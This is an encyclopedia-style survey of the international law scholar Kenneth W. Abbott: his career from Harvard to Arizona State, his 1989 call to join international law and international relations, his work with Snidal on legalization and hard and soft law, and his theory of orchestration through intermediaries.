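# Kenneth W. Abbott: career and principal works of an international law scholar at Arizona State University

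## Education and career, from Harvard Law School to Arizona State

Kenneth W. Abbott is an American scholar of international law and international relations. He is now emeritus at Arizona State University (ASU), where he held the Jack E. Brown Chair in Law and was a professor of global studies. (He is not Frederick M. Abbott, another professor of international law.) He is best known for a 1989 article that urged international lawyers to learn from political scientists, and for his later work with the political scientist Duncan Snidal on binding and non-binding commitments and on how international organizations govern through other bodies. With Gary Marchant, a law professor at ASU, he also wrote about the regulation of nanotechnology.

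Abbott wanted to combine international law and international relations, whose scholars ask different questions about the same events. International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding between them, and its scholars ask what the rules are and whether anyone has broken them. International relations is the branch of political science that studies how states behave toward one another and why. Anne van Aaken (2008), in *Towards Behavioral International Law and Economics*, gives an example of a typical lawyer's question, whether the invasion of Iraq violated the Charter of the United Nations. A political scientist would be more likely to ask why the United States invaded and whether the Charter affected the decision.

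A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Van Aaken points out that this consent keeps a treaty valid even if the treaty has no effect on anyone's conduct. States also make unwritten law through custom, which consists of what states do together with their belief that the law requires it. Dunoff and Pollack's *Reversing Field* traces custom to a sequence of claims and counterclaims. A non-binding instrument, such as a declaration or a code of conduct, may have much the same wording as a treaty, but it creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores one may annoy its partners but does not break the law. For van Aaken, a lawyer who wants to know what the law is must therefore leave such instruments out of the list of sources, however much they change what states do; a political scientist has no such reason to ignore them.

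### From private practice to trade sanctions

According to his curriculum vitae, *Kenneth W. Abbott* (2021), Abbott received a bachelor's degree in government from Cornell University in 1966 and a degree from Harvard Law School in 1969, where he was on the *Harvard Law Review*. He spent 1969–70 in the lawyers' program of VISTA, a federal anti-poverty service, then practiced law for seven years at Harris Beach, a firm in Rochester, New York. After a research fellowship at Harvard Law School in 1977–78, he joined Northwestern University's law school as an associate professor. He became a full professor in 1982 and held the Elizabeth Froehling Horner chair from 1993 until he left in 2005. He also received a courtesy appointment in Northwestern's political science department in 1993 and directed the university's Center for International and Comparative Studies from 1999 to 2003.

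His early articles were mostly about American trade law, especially export controls, the rules a government uses to forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad. The articles had little to do with political science. *Linking Trade to Political Goals* (Abbott, 1981) examined the late 1970s, when the executive branch restricted private exports in an unprecedented variety of ways to serve foreign policy. The executive branch drew its power mainly from the Export Administration Act of 1969, in which Congress let the president prohibit or curtail exports for the purposes the Act named.

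*Defining the Extraterritorial Reach of American Export Controls* (Abbott, 1984) examined a dispute between the United States and its allies. The Reagan administration had claimed authority over conduct outside the United States in order to delay a pipeline that would carry Soviet natural gas to Western Europe. Other governments had complained about such claims for years, and the pipeline sanctions drew their strongest complaints yet. Abbott judged the sanctions' jurisdictional reach unprecedented in several respects. He had testified twice in the Senate in 1983, before a subcommittee of the Foreign Relations Committee in June and before the Finance Committee in August.

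Abbott appears to have been thinking about export controls as a collective goods problem before 1989, judging by two titles in the Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law's *Publications For Kenneth Abbott*: "The Trading Nation's Dilemma" (1985) and "Collective Goods, Mobile Resources, and Extraterritorial Trade Controls" (1988). Economists call a benefit a collective good when nobody can withhold it from those who did not contribute to it. Legal authority alone does not make an export ban effective. Enough suppliers must keep to the ban, and each would rather leave the sacrifice to the others. If the United States refuses to sell a turbine and another country sells one instead, the American manufacturer loses the order, with very little effect on the buyer.

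### The 1989 "Prospectus"

Abbott offered these tools to other international lawyers in his article *Modern International Relations Theory: A Prospectus for International Lawyers* (1989). He wrote that international law and international relations had long developed separately. He attributed much of this to Realism, the dominant theory of international relations, which explains states' behavior by their power and had offered little to students of law. During the 1980s, other theorists began to study "international regimes", the norms and rules that govern an area such as trade. Because this work gave rules a place in political science, Abbott saw a long-overdue chance to reunite the two fields.

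Abbott asked lawyers to borrow two things. One was elementary game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The prisoner's dilemma is an example. Suppose two countries each choose between low and high tariffs. Each gains 3 if both choose low and 1 if both choose high. If only one chooses high, it gains 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better with high tariffs whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both choose high and each gains 1 instead of 3.

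If the two countries meet every year and each answers a breach by keeping its tariffs high permanently, a country that cheats gets 4 once and 1 a year after that, while a country that keeps its word gets 3 a year. Keeping its word is better for a country as long as its government values a gain next year at least a third as much as the same gain now. This requires no world police force, but the two governments must agree on what counts as a breach and be able to notice one. Treaties and international organizations can help with both. Abbott followed up the point about noticing breaches in "Trust but Verify", a 1993 article on arms control about how treaties produce information.

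If two countries only need to settle on the same radio frequency, neither gains by departing from it once they have chosen, so their agreement needs little enforcement. Snidal had predicted in 1985 that states would design agreements for such coordination problems differently from agreements for prisoner's dilemmas. This approach appeals to lawyers because it lets them treat a clause on inspection or penalties as an answer to an identifiable problem rather than a matter of drafting tradition.

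Abbott also borrowed an analogy with markets. Buyers and sellers sometimes fail to strike a bargain that would suit them both, because information is expensive or because each hopes that someone else will pay. Abbott used the term "political market failure" for cases where states miss gains from cooperation in a similar way. He put most weight on what the political scientist Robert Keohane had called the demand side, or why rational states want regimes, because lawyers can learn from it what legal rules and institutions are for. But states may want a regime and still fail to create one. Slaughter, Tulumello and Wood (1998), in *International Law and International Relations Theory*, cite Abbott for the argument that a regime which provides a collective good faces its own collective-action problem, since someone has to bear the burden of building it.

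Lawyers took up Abbott's article quickly. Slaughter and her co-authors, who also credit Abbott with the call for a "joint discipline", searched a legal database in December 1997 and found 91 citations to the article, 34 of them since 1995. They found only 41 citations in the legal literature to *After Hegemony*, the 1984 book in which Keohane set out much of the theory, and 39 of those came after 1993. The dates fit equally well with lawyers having found Keohane through Abbott's article or through one that Slaughter published in 1993, and she and her colleagues call their measure crude.

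In 2000 the *Yale Journal of International Law*, which had published the "Prospectus", marked its twenty-fifth anniversary with commentaries on its most-cited articles. Shapiro's *The Ten Most-Cited Works from The Yale Journal of International Law* ranked them by citations in the legal and social-science journals that the Social Sciences Citation Index covers. Abbott tied for first place with Lea Brilmayer, who had written on secession and self-determination. The ranking counted citations whether or not the citing scholars agreed with the article. The "Prospectus" may have been cited so often partly because it had few competitors as an introduction. *Political Science Research on International Law* (2012), published more than twenty years after the "Prospectus", describes it as the last major essay to survey the relevant political science broadly.

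### Who learns from whom

Some international lawyers thought the exchange between international law and international relations was one-sided. Jan Klabbers warned that interdisciplinary work usually means one discipline imposing its vocabulary and methods on another, and that international relations was the more powerful of these two. In *The Politics of International Law and the Perils and Promises of Interdisciplinarity* (2013), an editorial for the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, an international relations scholar on the journal's board calls Abbott's original proposal probably the clearest evidence of this danger. Abbott had wanted lawyers to turn from "formalists" into "functionalists" and learn to generate hypotheses. International relations would thus supply the theory, and international law would supply the raw material, an "immense reservoir of information about legal rules"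 for political scientists.

A political scientist who takes only raw material from lawyers can get the law wrong, so the complaint is about more than professional pride. Dunoff and Pollack, who want the two fields to keep working together, list some of the resulting errors. Political scientists have tended to equate international law with treaties and to neglect custom. They have studied the rulings of international courts, though most interpretation of the law happens elsewhere. They count how often states comply as if each rule had one clear meaning. Lawyers of nearly every school accept that many rules allow several reasonable readings, and compliance rates for those rules mean little.

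The Leiden editorial, however, reaches a different conclusion from Klabbers. It attributes the danger less to the border between the disciplines than to disagreements within each discipline about what counts as research. A lawyer may have more in common with some political scientists than with some fellow lawyers. If that is right, the weakness of the "Prospectus" was that it treated a single school, the rationalist one, as representative of a whole field.

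Abbott came to a similar view. He looked back at the article for the anniversary issue, in *Commentary, Modern International Relations Theory* (2000), and went further in *Toward a Richer Institutionalism for International Law and Policy* (2005). He observed that scholars of international relations divide into schools. Realists focus on power, Institutionalists (the school behind the "Prospectus") on the incentives that lead states to cooperate, Liberals on officials and citizens within the state, and Constructivists on norms, identity and persuasion. The schools treat one another as rivals, but real policy problems cut across all of them. Institutionalism ought to have been the natural framework for lawyers, but Abbott thought it had lost much of its use to them because its adherents considered only states and treated them only as rational calculators.

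In *Enriching Rational Choice Institutionalism for the Study of International Law* (2008), Abbott argued that a theory of bargains among states explains little where nonstate groups matter or where an international regime becomes entangled in domestic politics. A model of a game between two governments, for example, leaves out campaigners who shame a company into adopting a code of conduct. He therefore proposed keeping the rationalist core and adding insights from other schools of thought.

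Van Aaken, commenting on the 2008 article, agreed that rational choice should be the starting point and that it needed enriching, and she suggested behavioral economics as one way to do it. She also warned that scholars should not add variables to a simple model that already answers the question. She noted that classical game theory was enough for Laurence Helfer's study of how international law has come to depend less on the consent of states. The revision has a real drawback in this respect. The 1989 tools were narrow, but they linked a type of problem to a type of institution, while a theory that includes power, interests, norms and persuasion may fit any outcome after the fact. Abbott did not claim in 2005 to have worked out the full theory, nor did he answer Klabbers. He gave lawyers a wider choice of political science, but ideas still moved mostly from political science to law.

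### Arizona State, honors and advisory work

Abbott dates his first posts at Arizona State University (ASU) from 2005, when he became Willard H. Pedrick Distinguished Research Scholar in the law college and professor of global studies in what is now the School of Politics and Global Studies. His ASU faculty profile, *Kenneth Abbott*, gives 2006 as the year he joined. He was Jack E. Brown Professor of Law from 2012 and held the Brown chair from 2017 to 2019, when his list of regular posts ends. By September 2021 he was using the title emeritus in both law and global studies.

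He largely stopped writing about trade in these years. He became a faculty fellow of the university's Center for Law, Science and Innovation and began publishing on nanotechnology with Marchant in 2006. With Snidal he developed the idea of orchestration, a way of governing through willing intermediaries, and he applied it to climate change and sustainable development. He also taught abroad. According to the ASU News article *Abbott serves as visiting professor in Belgium*, he was the first American to visit as part of the Global Law School at the Catholic University of Leuven.

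Abbott received his main honors late in his career, from political scientists as much as from lawyers. Université Laval in Quebec gave him an honorary doctorate in international studies in 2016. In February 2017, the International Law Section of the International Studies Association, a scholarly society for international relations, made him the first recipient of its Distinguished Scholar Award. He was Karl W. Deutsch Visiting Professor at the WZB, a social science research center in Berlin, in 2017–18.

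Most of his advisory work has been for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body through which mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate their policies. He was a visiting scholar there in April 2004. In 2014–15 he consulted on its survey of how international organizations help countries align their regulations, and from 2015 to 2018 on a project about networks of national regulators who deal directly with one another. The second project led to a 2018 OECD working paper, which he wrote with Céline Kauffmann and J. Lee.

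He has continued to publish since retiring. He and Thomas Biersteker edited *Informal Governance in World Politics* (Cambridge University Press, 2024), and The Loop's *Articles by Kenneth W. Abbott* (2026) lists a March 2026 piece with Benjamin Faude on how well international institutions withstand crises.

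## When binding law works better and when soft law does

In his 1989 "Prospectus", Abbott urged lawyers to learn from political scientists, and he went on to write with one, Duncan Snidal, for more than two decades. Snidal taught at the University of Chicago and later at Oxford. In their first major article together, *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), they gave two reasons why governments set up these organizations. An organization centralizes work that states would otherwise do piecemeal, and it has some independence, so it can inspect or arbitrate where no single government would be trusted to. In 2021 they collected much of their joint work, including later articles on orchestration, in *The Spectrum of International Institutions*.

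Abbott and Snidal's best-known work on law appeared in the summer 2000 issue of *International Organization*, a political science journal. The whole issue was about "legalization", the degree to which an international arrangement has the features of law. Abbott, Snidal and three colleagues defined the term in one article. In a second, Abbott and Snidal used that definition to explain why states sometimes want binding law and sometimes prefer soft law.

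### Obligation, precision and delegation

In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues measured legalization along three dimensions. Obligation means a rule legally binds states, so one state can bring a legal claim against another for breaking it. Precision means the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation means states have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. An American statute that caps emissions of a pollutant ranks high on all three because it binds residents and sets a definite limit, which courts and an agency apply.

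Each dimension is a matter of degree. The founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a binding treaty, but it requires members only to "endeavor" to adopt some domestic economic policies. Most arms control treaties let a country withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Precision ranges from "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" to "do not drive recklessly". Delegation ranges from courts with binding powers, through arbitration and mediation, to ordinary political bargaining.

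Drafters can set the three levels separately, but the effect of one often depends on another. A vague rule becomes more precise as a court applies it in case after case, as American courts did with the Sherman Act's ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade. Vagueness can thus add to a court's power. At the 1998 Rome conference on an international criminal court, the United States did not want to delegate broad authority, so it pressed for precise definitions of every offense. Without a court, each government interprets its own duties and can choose the reading that suits it.

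The definition of legalization deliberately leaves out how much a rule demands and whether anyone obeys it. Abbott and colleagues point out that if compliance were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether legalization increases compliance. They also dropped the requirement that a sovereign be ready to enforce the law. Many political scientists had used that test and paid little attention to international law, since almost no international institution passes it.

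### Two ozone treaties

The treaties that protect the ozone layer show how the scheme works. The 1985 Vienna Convention was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. It bound its parties, but it stated most of their duties in general terms and set up no independent body to apply them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol added limits on named chemicals and dates for meeting them. Obligation stayed high and precision rose from low to high. Delegation stayed low because the Protocol gave no outside body significant authority to implement its rules. The parties later added a procedure for dealing with noncompliance. Abbott and colleagues thought it had affected behavior somewhat, though it fell short of having a third party decide disputes.

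They placed two other agreements further apart. TRIPs, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property, has binding and detailed rules, and a tribunal to apply them. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the two sides in the Cold War agreed on principles about borders, security and human rights, was explicitly not binding. Its signatories specified that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty.

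| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPs | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Ozone Convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The labels are rough because the table allows only "high" or "low", even for the Helsinki Final Act, which Abbott and colleagues call "moderately precise" in their text. They rank the combinations by giving obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision, but warn against reading the result as a strict order. The labels can also become outdated even when a treaty's text stays the same. In 2000, the main reason to rate the WTO's delegation as high was its appellate tribunal. The tribunal lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments for years.

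### What states gain from binding law and what it costs them

The second article, Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), uses "hard law" for binding rules that are precise, or that some authority can make precise. Soft law is whatever falls short of this in obligation, precision or delegation, so a binding but vague treaty counts as soft. (Abbott's ASU colleague Marchant uses the term differently, for expectations that government does not directly enforce.)

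Hard law's main advantage is that it makes promises more credible. In the tariff example from the "Prospectus", a country that cheats gains 4 in the first year instead of 3. If a legal ruling would reduce its gain by more than 1, it has no reason to cheat even once. Some of that loss comes from lawful retaliation and some from damage to its reputation, since a government that breaks one treaty gives others reason to doubt the rest. Abbott and Snidal give the example of the United States, which frequently broke its treaties with Indian tribes in the nineteenth century but took care to distinguish them from its agreements with European countries. They infer that the damage to its reputation would otherwise have spread to all its legal agreements.

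Hard law also helps with what economists call incomplete contracts. Negotiators cannot foresee every case, and a court or agency can fill the gaps later without a new round of bargaining.

Binding law also has disadvantages. Governments negotiate harder over commitments they will find difficult to escape, and a treaty usually needs ratification at home. Each government also gives up some freedom to decide for itself. It gives up the most when it delegates decisions to a tribunal, which may rule in ways that no government expected when it signed.

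Soft law can reduce both costs and is especially useful under uncertainty. Suppose a government expects to gain $8 billion from phasing out a chemical, but the cost could be $2 billion or $20 billion, with equal probability. A binding, precise duty would cost it $11 billion on average, so it refuses to sign. Under a nonbinding plan, it can find out the cost first and go ahead only if the cost is low. It then nets $6 billion half the time, or $3 billion on average. But a government whose cost turns out to be low can pretend that it is high.

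Soft law also helps states with different goals compromise. Some will accept a binding duty if the wording is flexible, while others will accept precise wording if it isn't binding. Relative power also affects the choice. Abbott and Snidal, citing a study by Doremus, note that the United States pursued legalized arrangements for biotechnology patents, where bargaining power was fairly equal. It relied on bilateral political bargaining for semiconductors, where it was strongest.

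Soft law can lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational, but the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned many of its ideas into binding duties. Soft law may also be all that states need for a technical standard, which, like a shared radio frequency, needs little enforcement. Abbott and colleagues therefore did not treat more legalization as better or predict that it would increase over time. They noted that legalization had decreased when states moved from fixed to floating exchange rates.

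Ku and Diehl (2009) made Abbott and Snidal's article the first selection in *International Law*, a collection of readings. They took from it that international law is not inherently weak or strong, because states choose its form. The article's evidence for this is fairly thin, since Abbott and Snidal called their examples illustrative and set out no formal rules for coding them. The examples show that states could have chosen soft law for the reasons given, but not how often they did.

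Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, observed that scholars had still not reached consensus about soft law. One of their own explanations for why governments choose it is the harm that punishment causes. A trade sanction usually hurts the country that imposes it as well as its target. Harder law may therefore deter some breaches but make the remaining ones more damaging for everybody. On this account, a government might choose soft law even if it cared little about sovereignty and knew all the consequences in advance.

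### Law without the three features

In *Alternatives to "Legalization"* (2001), the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the international lawyer Stephen Toope called the definition itself unnecessarily narrow. They see law as a social phenomenon that grows out of a society's practices, beliefs and traditions, so its influence depends on whether people find it legitimate and whether it fits what they already do. The three dimensions fit custom poorly, because a customary rule with no agreed text and no court would get the same labels as the Vienna Ozone Convention, even if states had followed it for centuries. Finnemore and Toope also point to "interstitial law", the implicit rules that operate in and around the written ones.

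The editors of the special issue, who did not include Abbott, replied in a short, irritable *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001). They adapted a joke attributed to Mark Twain to suggest that criticizing other people's concepts is easier than producing new ones. More seriously, they argued that the critics had offered no alternative that was both broader and equally coherent.

The original articles contain a better defense. Abbott and colleagues called theirs a working definition and said they were not trying to settle what law is. A few identifiable features let a researcher compare an ozone treaty with a trade agreement, which is hard to do with "practices, beliefs and traditions". In the companion article, Abbott and Snidal admitted that they did not deal with custom systematically, but their impression was that much modern custom comes from deliberate political action, so much of their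 analysis would apply to it too.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about scope, but Finnemore and Toope also had a stronger complaint, that the definition came with no theory of what makes states feel obliged. Abbott and colleagues assume that states already accept international law as a system, then ask whether states have accepted a particular rule as part of it. They do not explain the acceptance. This affects the argument about credibility. If rules bind partly because people think them legitimate, a government cannot make a promise credible just by choosing binding words and a tribunal. Toope and a co-author later developed an account of obligation from the work of the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who had listed qualities that make people loyal to the law, such as clarity and a match between the rules and what officials do.

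### When soft and hard rules conflict

Ku and Diehl observed that different forms of law tend to interact and build on one another. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argued that they can also work against one another. A country that dislikes a binding rule can promote a nonbinding text in a friendlier forum, then use it to cast doubt on what the rule means. They argued that such conflict can soften a hard regime and harden a soft one, and they expect it mainly where countries disagree about who should gain and who should bear the burdens.

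Soft law is easier to agree on than binding law, but it can lose much of that advantage when binding rules give it legal effect. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, issues recommendations that governments may ignore. Since 1995, however, WTO rules have presumed that a national food measure is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. Because a recommendation can now help decide a trade dispute, governments that disagree about genetically modified food have reason to fight over the wording of Codex standards almost as they would over a treaty.

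Shaffer and Pollack consider earlier studies of hard and soft law as alternatives or complements incomplete rather than wrong. Abbott and his co-authors had recognized some of the problems. They wrote that the legal implications of soft instruments were "hotly contested" in many areas, and that nonbinding declarations could lead over time to customary law. But they mostly looked at one agreement at a time to explain why states choose soft law. This approach works well for ozone, where the Protocol built on the Convention, and less well for genetically modified food, where a government can look for a rival set of rules.

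### Low-cost institutions and informal governance

In *Choosing Low-Cost Institutions in Global Governance* (2021), Abbott and Benjamin Faude, a political scientist at the University of Glasgow, applied the reasoning about costs to organizations. Low-cost institutions are easier to create, run, change and leave than treaty-based bodies, and their members give up less sovereignty. Examples include networks of national regulators, partnerships between public and private bodies, and the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of large economies with no founding treaty. Abbott and Faude thought these institutions were poorly suited to creating and enforcing binding commitments but useful for many other tasks.

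Informal bodies were marginal in the 2000 scheme, whose table put the Group of 7, a forum of rich countries, in the bottom row with spheres of influence and the balance of power. *Informal Governance in World Politics*, which Abbott and Thomas Biersteker published in 2024, made such arrangements its main subject. Informality does not always keep an institution quick or inexpensive, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that newer informal arrangements risked reproducing the faults of formal ones: cumbersome decisions, unwieldy agendas and privileged influence for the wealthiest participants.

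### The 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19

A crisis tests these arrangements because governments under pressure are tempted to look after themselves. In *International institutions in hard times*, Faude had complained that international relations scholars had not studied how having many overlapping institutions affects the ability to operate under stress. He and Abbott took this up in a conference paper, *Does The System Work?*, which compared a centralized system of formal organizations with a decentralized one that combines formal and informal bodies. They argued that the decentralized system is more resilient at any given time, and that centralized systems become more rigid, and so more vulnerable, as they age.

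Their more recent work emphasizes the formal bodies more. *Is global governance fit for crisis?* (Faude and Abbott 2026) summarizes their longer paper in *International Studies Review*. They define resilience as the capacity to absorb stress and adapt to it. "Robust" institutions, typically formal organizations with legal rules, are good at absorbing stress because members find it harder to abandon binding commitments. "Flexible" ones, such as the G20, are good at adapting. A system with too many robust institutions may be unable to act, while one with too many flexible institutions may coordinate only weakly.

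They compared two crises. In the financial crisis that began in 2008, the IMF provided emergency finance and the WTO discouraged countries from shutting out imports. Flexible arrangements worked alongside them. The G20's leaders in effect became a global crisis committee, and central banks lent one another currency through swap lines. Governments also agreed on stricter standards for banks, known as Basel III. The Carnegie Endowment similarly describes the crisis as having seemed to confirm that both the old institutions and the revived G20 were robust.

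The response to Covid-19 went worse. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinated it but had no enforcement power, and many governments acted alone, especially on vaccines. Public bodies and foundations improvised new partnerships, including COVAX, which was meant to distribute vaccines fairly across countries. Faude and Abbott call these partnerships impressive but limited in effect. Wealthy countries had made no strong, binding commitment to use them and bought vaccines for themselves instead. Faude and Abbott conclude that flexible arrangements need binding ones alongside them, as well as political leaders and people able to improvise with existing institutions.

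Two cases cannot establish this, because the crises differed in other ways. In 2008 the largest economies all stood to gain from stopping the panic. In early 2021 a vaccine dose used in one country could not go to another, so a binding promise to share would have been harder to obtain and to keep.

The division between robust and flexible also fits awkwardly with the 2000 article's three dimensions of obligation, precision and delegation. That article listed the IMF among bodies with considerable delegated authority but little legal obligation, while the later one treats it as a model of robustness. Basel III is detailed but does not bind governments until they write it into their own law. Conversely, health already had a binding treaty before Covid-19, the International Health Regulations, which covered nearly every country. On the 2000 dimensions, the pandemic response lacked delegation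 more than obligation, because no outside body could make governments comply.

Faude and Abbott see amendments to those regulations and a new WHO pandemic agreement as attempts to add binding commitments without losing flexibility. The WHO's member states adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left one of the most disputed subjects, how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to an annex they had yet to negotiate.

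## Orchestration and governing through intermediaries

A treaty on working conditions affects a factory only if the government there enforces it. Reports of sweatshops and child labor, and disasters such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, led campaigners to demand stricter rules for multinational companies. Most companies resisted binding rules, though a growing number accepted voluntary ones. Companies and nongovernmental organizations, separately or together, began to write standards and ask firms to follow them. In a 2009 article, *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal found these schemes promising. But they argued that governments and international organizations did too little to support the good ones and steer the rest, a failure they called an "orchestration deficit".

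Abbott and Snidal concentrated on schemes that deal with prisoner's dilemmas. A factory that goes without safety equipment saves money whatever its competitors do, so a safety standard, unlike an agreed radio frequency, needs enforcement. Their 2000 article implies that binding law is most useful in such cases. Private schemes cannot make law, so they need customers, investors or campaigners to notice which firms keep their commitments and reward them.

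### The governance triangle

Abbott and Snidal sorted the schemes on a "governance triangle" with states at one corner, firms at another and civil society groups at the third. A scheme's place on the triangle depends on the share each group has in running it. *International Regulation Without International Government* (Abbott and Snidal 2010) describes seven zones. One group dominates each of the three corner zones, two groups share each of the three zones between the corners, and all three groups have a significant part in the middle zone.

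The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) sits in the middle because companies, governments and NGOs run it together. It asks oil and mining companies to publish what they pay to governments, and governments to publish what they receive. Two carbon-offset schemes belong near the corners. An offset is a cut in emissions that a buyer pays for to make up for its own emissions. Abbott's chapter on climate governance, *Orchestration* (2018), lists the Verified Carbon Standard as a business scheme and the Gold Standard as a civil society one.

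In a 2009 book chapter on the triangle, Abbott and Snidal argued that a scheme needs independence, representativeness, expertise and the operational capacity to carry out its rules. A single type of actor rarely has all four. A company knows its own factories and can change what happens in them, but outsiders have little reason to trust its reports about itself. An NGO is more independent but cannot enter a factory without permission. A government can send inspectors and impose fines, but usually only on its own territory.

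Mixed schemes can combine these strengths but don't always. In *Orchestrating Global Solution Networks*, Abbott and Hale (2014) observe that groups such as EITI are good at agreeing on standards but often lack the capacity to monitor them.

### Four ways to govern

The 2010 article was mainly about what international organizations could do to help. Critics who judged these organizations ineffective usually looked at treaties and procedures for settling disputes between states, then recommended more of both. Abbott and Snidal thought the organizations could achieve more by working with private bodies, as the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) already did.

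Abbott and Duncan Snidal developed the idea with the political scientists Philipp Genschel and Bernhard Zangl, and the four edited a book of case studies, *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015). Its opening chapter, *Orchestration*, says that an organization orchestrates when it enlists and supports willing intermediaries in order to influence a target. Orchestration is indirect because the organization works through intermediaries, and soft because it cannot command them.

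Suppose an environmental agency wants factories to pollute less. It can order them to, or negotiate a voluntary agreement with them. It can also hire a contractor to inspect them, whom it can dismiss for poor work. Or it can offer training and publicity to an NGO that already monitors the factories.

| | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Hierarchy: order the factories | Delegation: hire an inspector |
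| Soft | Collaboration: negotiate with the factories | Orchestration: support a willing NGO |

Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015), in *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, compare delegation and orchestration more closely. A governor that delegates can choose the most capable agent because it can pay, monitor and dismiss the agent. The main risk is that the agent will shirk. From the 1980s, for example, many cities hired private firms to run their water supplies under contracts that covered price, quality and maintenance. Many of the firms still spent too little on maintenance, and many cities later took the service back.

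An orchestrator cannot control its intermediaries, so it must look for ones that already share its goals. The main risk is that they will be willing but unable to help.

Governments rarely cancel weapons contracts, even after long delays and cost overruns, because changing supplier would be expensive and embarrassing. Abbott and colleagues therefore regard many of these contracts as orchestration in practice, though they are formally delegation. This view is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher has to judge how much control a governor has in practice before deciding which mode the governor is using.

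### UNEP and company reporting

UNEP wanted companies to publish comparable reports on their social and environmental effects but had no authority to require them. It made only limited progress in several years of dealing with companies directly. Abbott and Hale describe how it then joined two American nonprofits, CERES and the Tellus Institute, in bringing together the people who would form the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), launched in 1997. UNEP and the nonprofits were the orchestrators, GRI was the intermediary, and the companies were the targets.

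UNEP gave GRI administrative help in its early years and helped persuade the Dutch government to host its secretariat. The United Nations held GRI's launch event at the General Assembly. GRI wrote a reporting standard with advice from business, labor, investors and civil society, and promoted it to companies. UN support, including at the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development, helped make it the usual standard worldwide. By 2014 more than 1,800 companies were using it.

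That figure measures how many companies reported, and is weak evidence that they polluted less. GRI does not monitor or enforce the use of its standard, and Abbott and Snidal concede that an endorsement cannot make up for such gaps. UNEP's contribution is hard to isolate because investors and campaigners were also pressing companies for information, and the two nonprofits might have succeeded without UNEP.

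The 2015 book has a chapter on a similar UNEP project, the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). UNEP and the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility program, coordinated negotiations among investors. Signatories to the principles promised to consider environmental and social issues when they invested. UNEP had expertise and a good reputation but little access to financial firms. The investors who formed the PRI had that access, and UNEP's endorsement gave their network more standing.

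Abbott and Hale sort an orchestrator's techniques into initiating, supporting and shaping. UNEP initiated GRI by convening its founders and supported it with staff time and publicity. Shaping means steering an intermediary, for example by attaching conditions to help, as when the World Bank gave oil companies technical assistance only for projects that used natural gas instead of burning it off. In their 2009 article, Abbott and Snidal had distinguished "facilitative" orchestration, which relies on help and persuasion, from "directive" orchestration, which makes benefits depend on meeting set criteria. They thought facilitative orchestration had more potential to expand.

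### When orchestration works

Abbott and colleagues expect governors to orchestrate when they have little capacity of their own and when many others could veto a formal grant of authority. Suitable intermediaries must also exist. Orchestration is a poor choice when an intermediary would have to take large risks for someone else. In Renaissance Italy, city governments that depended on mercenary captains could not make them fight battles that endangered the captains' lives or livelihoods.

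Abbott and Hale think that to succeed, an orchestrator needs legitimacy in the eyes of those it wants to influence, something to offer them, and an organizational culture open to outsiders. They add "focality", a central position that leads others to look to an organization for guidance, but do not consider a dominant position essential.

They illustrate failure with a British scheme. In 2009 the UK's Department of Energy and Climate Change set up a body to award a quality seal to good carbon offsets. The British government had money and had successfully orchestrated other climate schemes, but the new body's rules excluded some leading private standards, including the Voluntary Carbon Standard (later renamed the Verified Carbon Standard). Offset sellers thought their own standards were better, doubted that the new body understood the market, and already looked to industry associations for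 guidance. The scheme closed in 2011.

A weak organization has more reason to orchestrate, but one that is too weak cannot do so successfully. The UN's High-Level Political Forum, created in 2012 to oversee work on sustainable development, has a very broad mandate but little authority or money. In *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development* (2014), Abbott and Bernstein concluded that it would have to rely on orchestration. By 2018 Abbott was using it as an example of a body likely to struggle, because it met only for short periods and had no staff of its own.

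According to the summary of *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), the book's case studies broadly confirmed the editors' hypotheses about when international organizations orchestrate. The cases also showed that states often welcomed orchestration, even though it can make an organization more independent of its member states.

An organization's members can hinder orchestration. In the International Labour Organization (ILO), workers and employers have formal seats alongside governments, and they have resisted its working with other NGOs and private groups. The evidence on focality is less clear. Cornis van der Lugt and Klaus Dingwerth present the PRI as a case of governing "where focality is low", while Abbott and Hale, discussing the same project, call UNEP "legitimate, focal and expert". Both descriptions may be right, because UNEP is central to environmental policy but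 not to finance. If so, a researcher can make a case meet the focality condition by choosing which field to consider.

Abbott and Hale also looked for orchestration in 223 global networks for which they had enough information, and found it in 53. At least one of six organizations (the American and British governments, UNEP, the World Bank, the WHO and the conservation group WWF) took part in 42 of the 53. They concluded that too few organizations use the method. Their figures cannot show how often it succeeds, because they took their networks from academic literature and a research project on such networks, so attempts that never produced a network would mostly be missing. The 2015 book also relies largely on case studies, though one chapter uses a field experiment on anonymous shell companies.

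### Willing but incapable, and accountable to whom?

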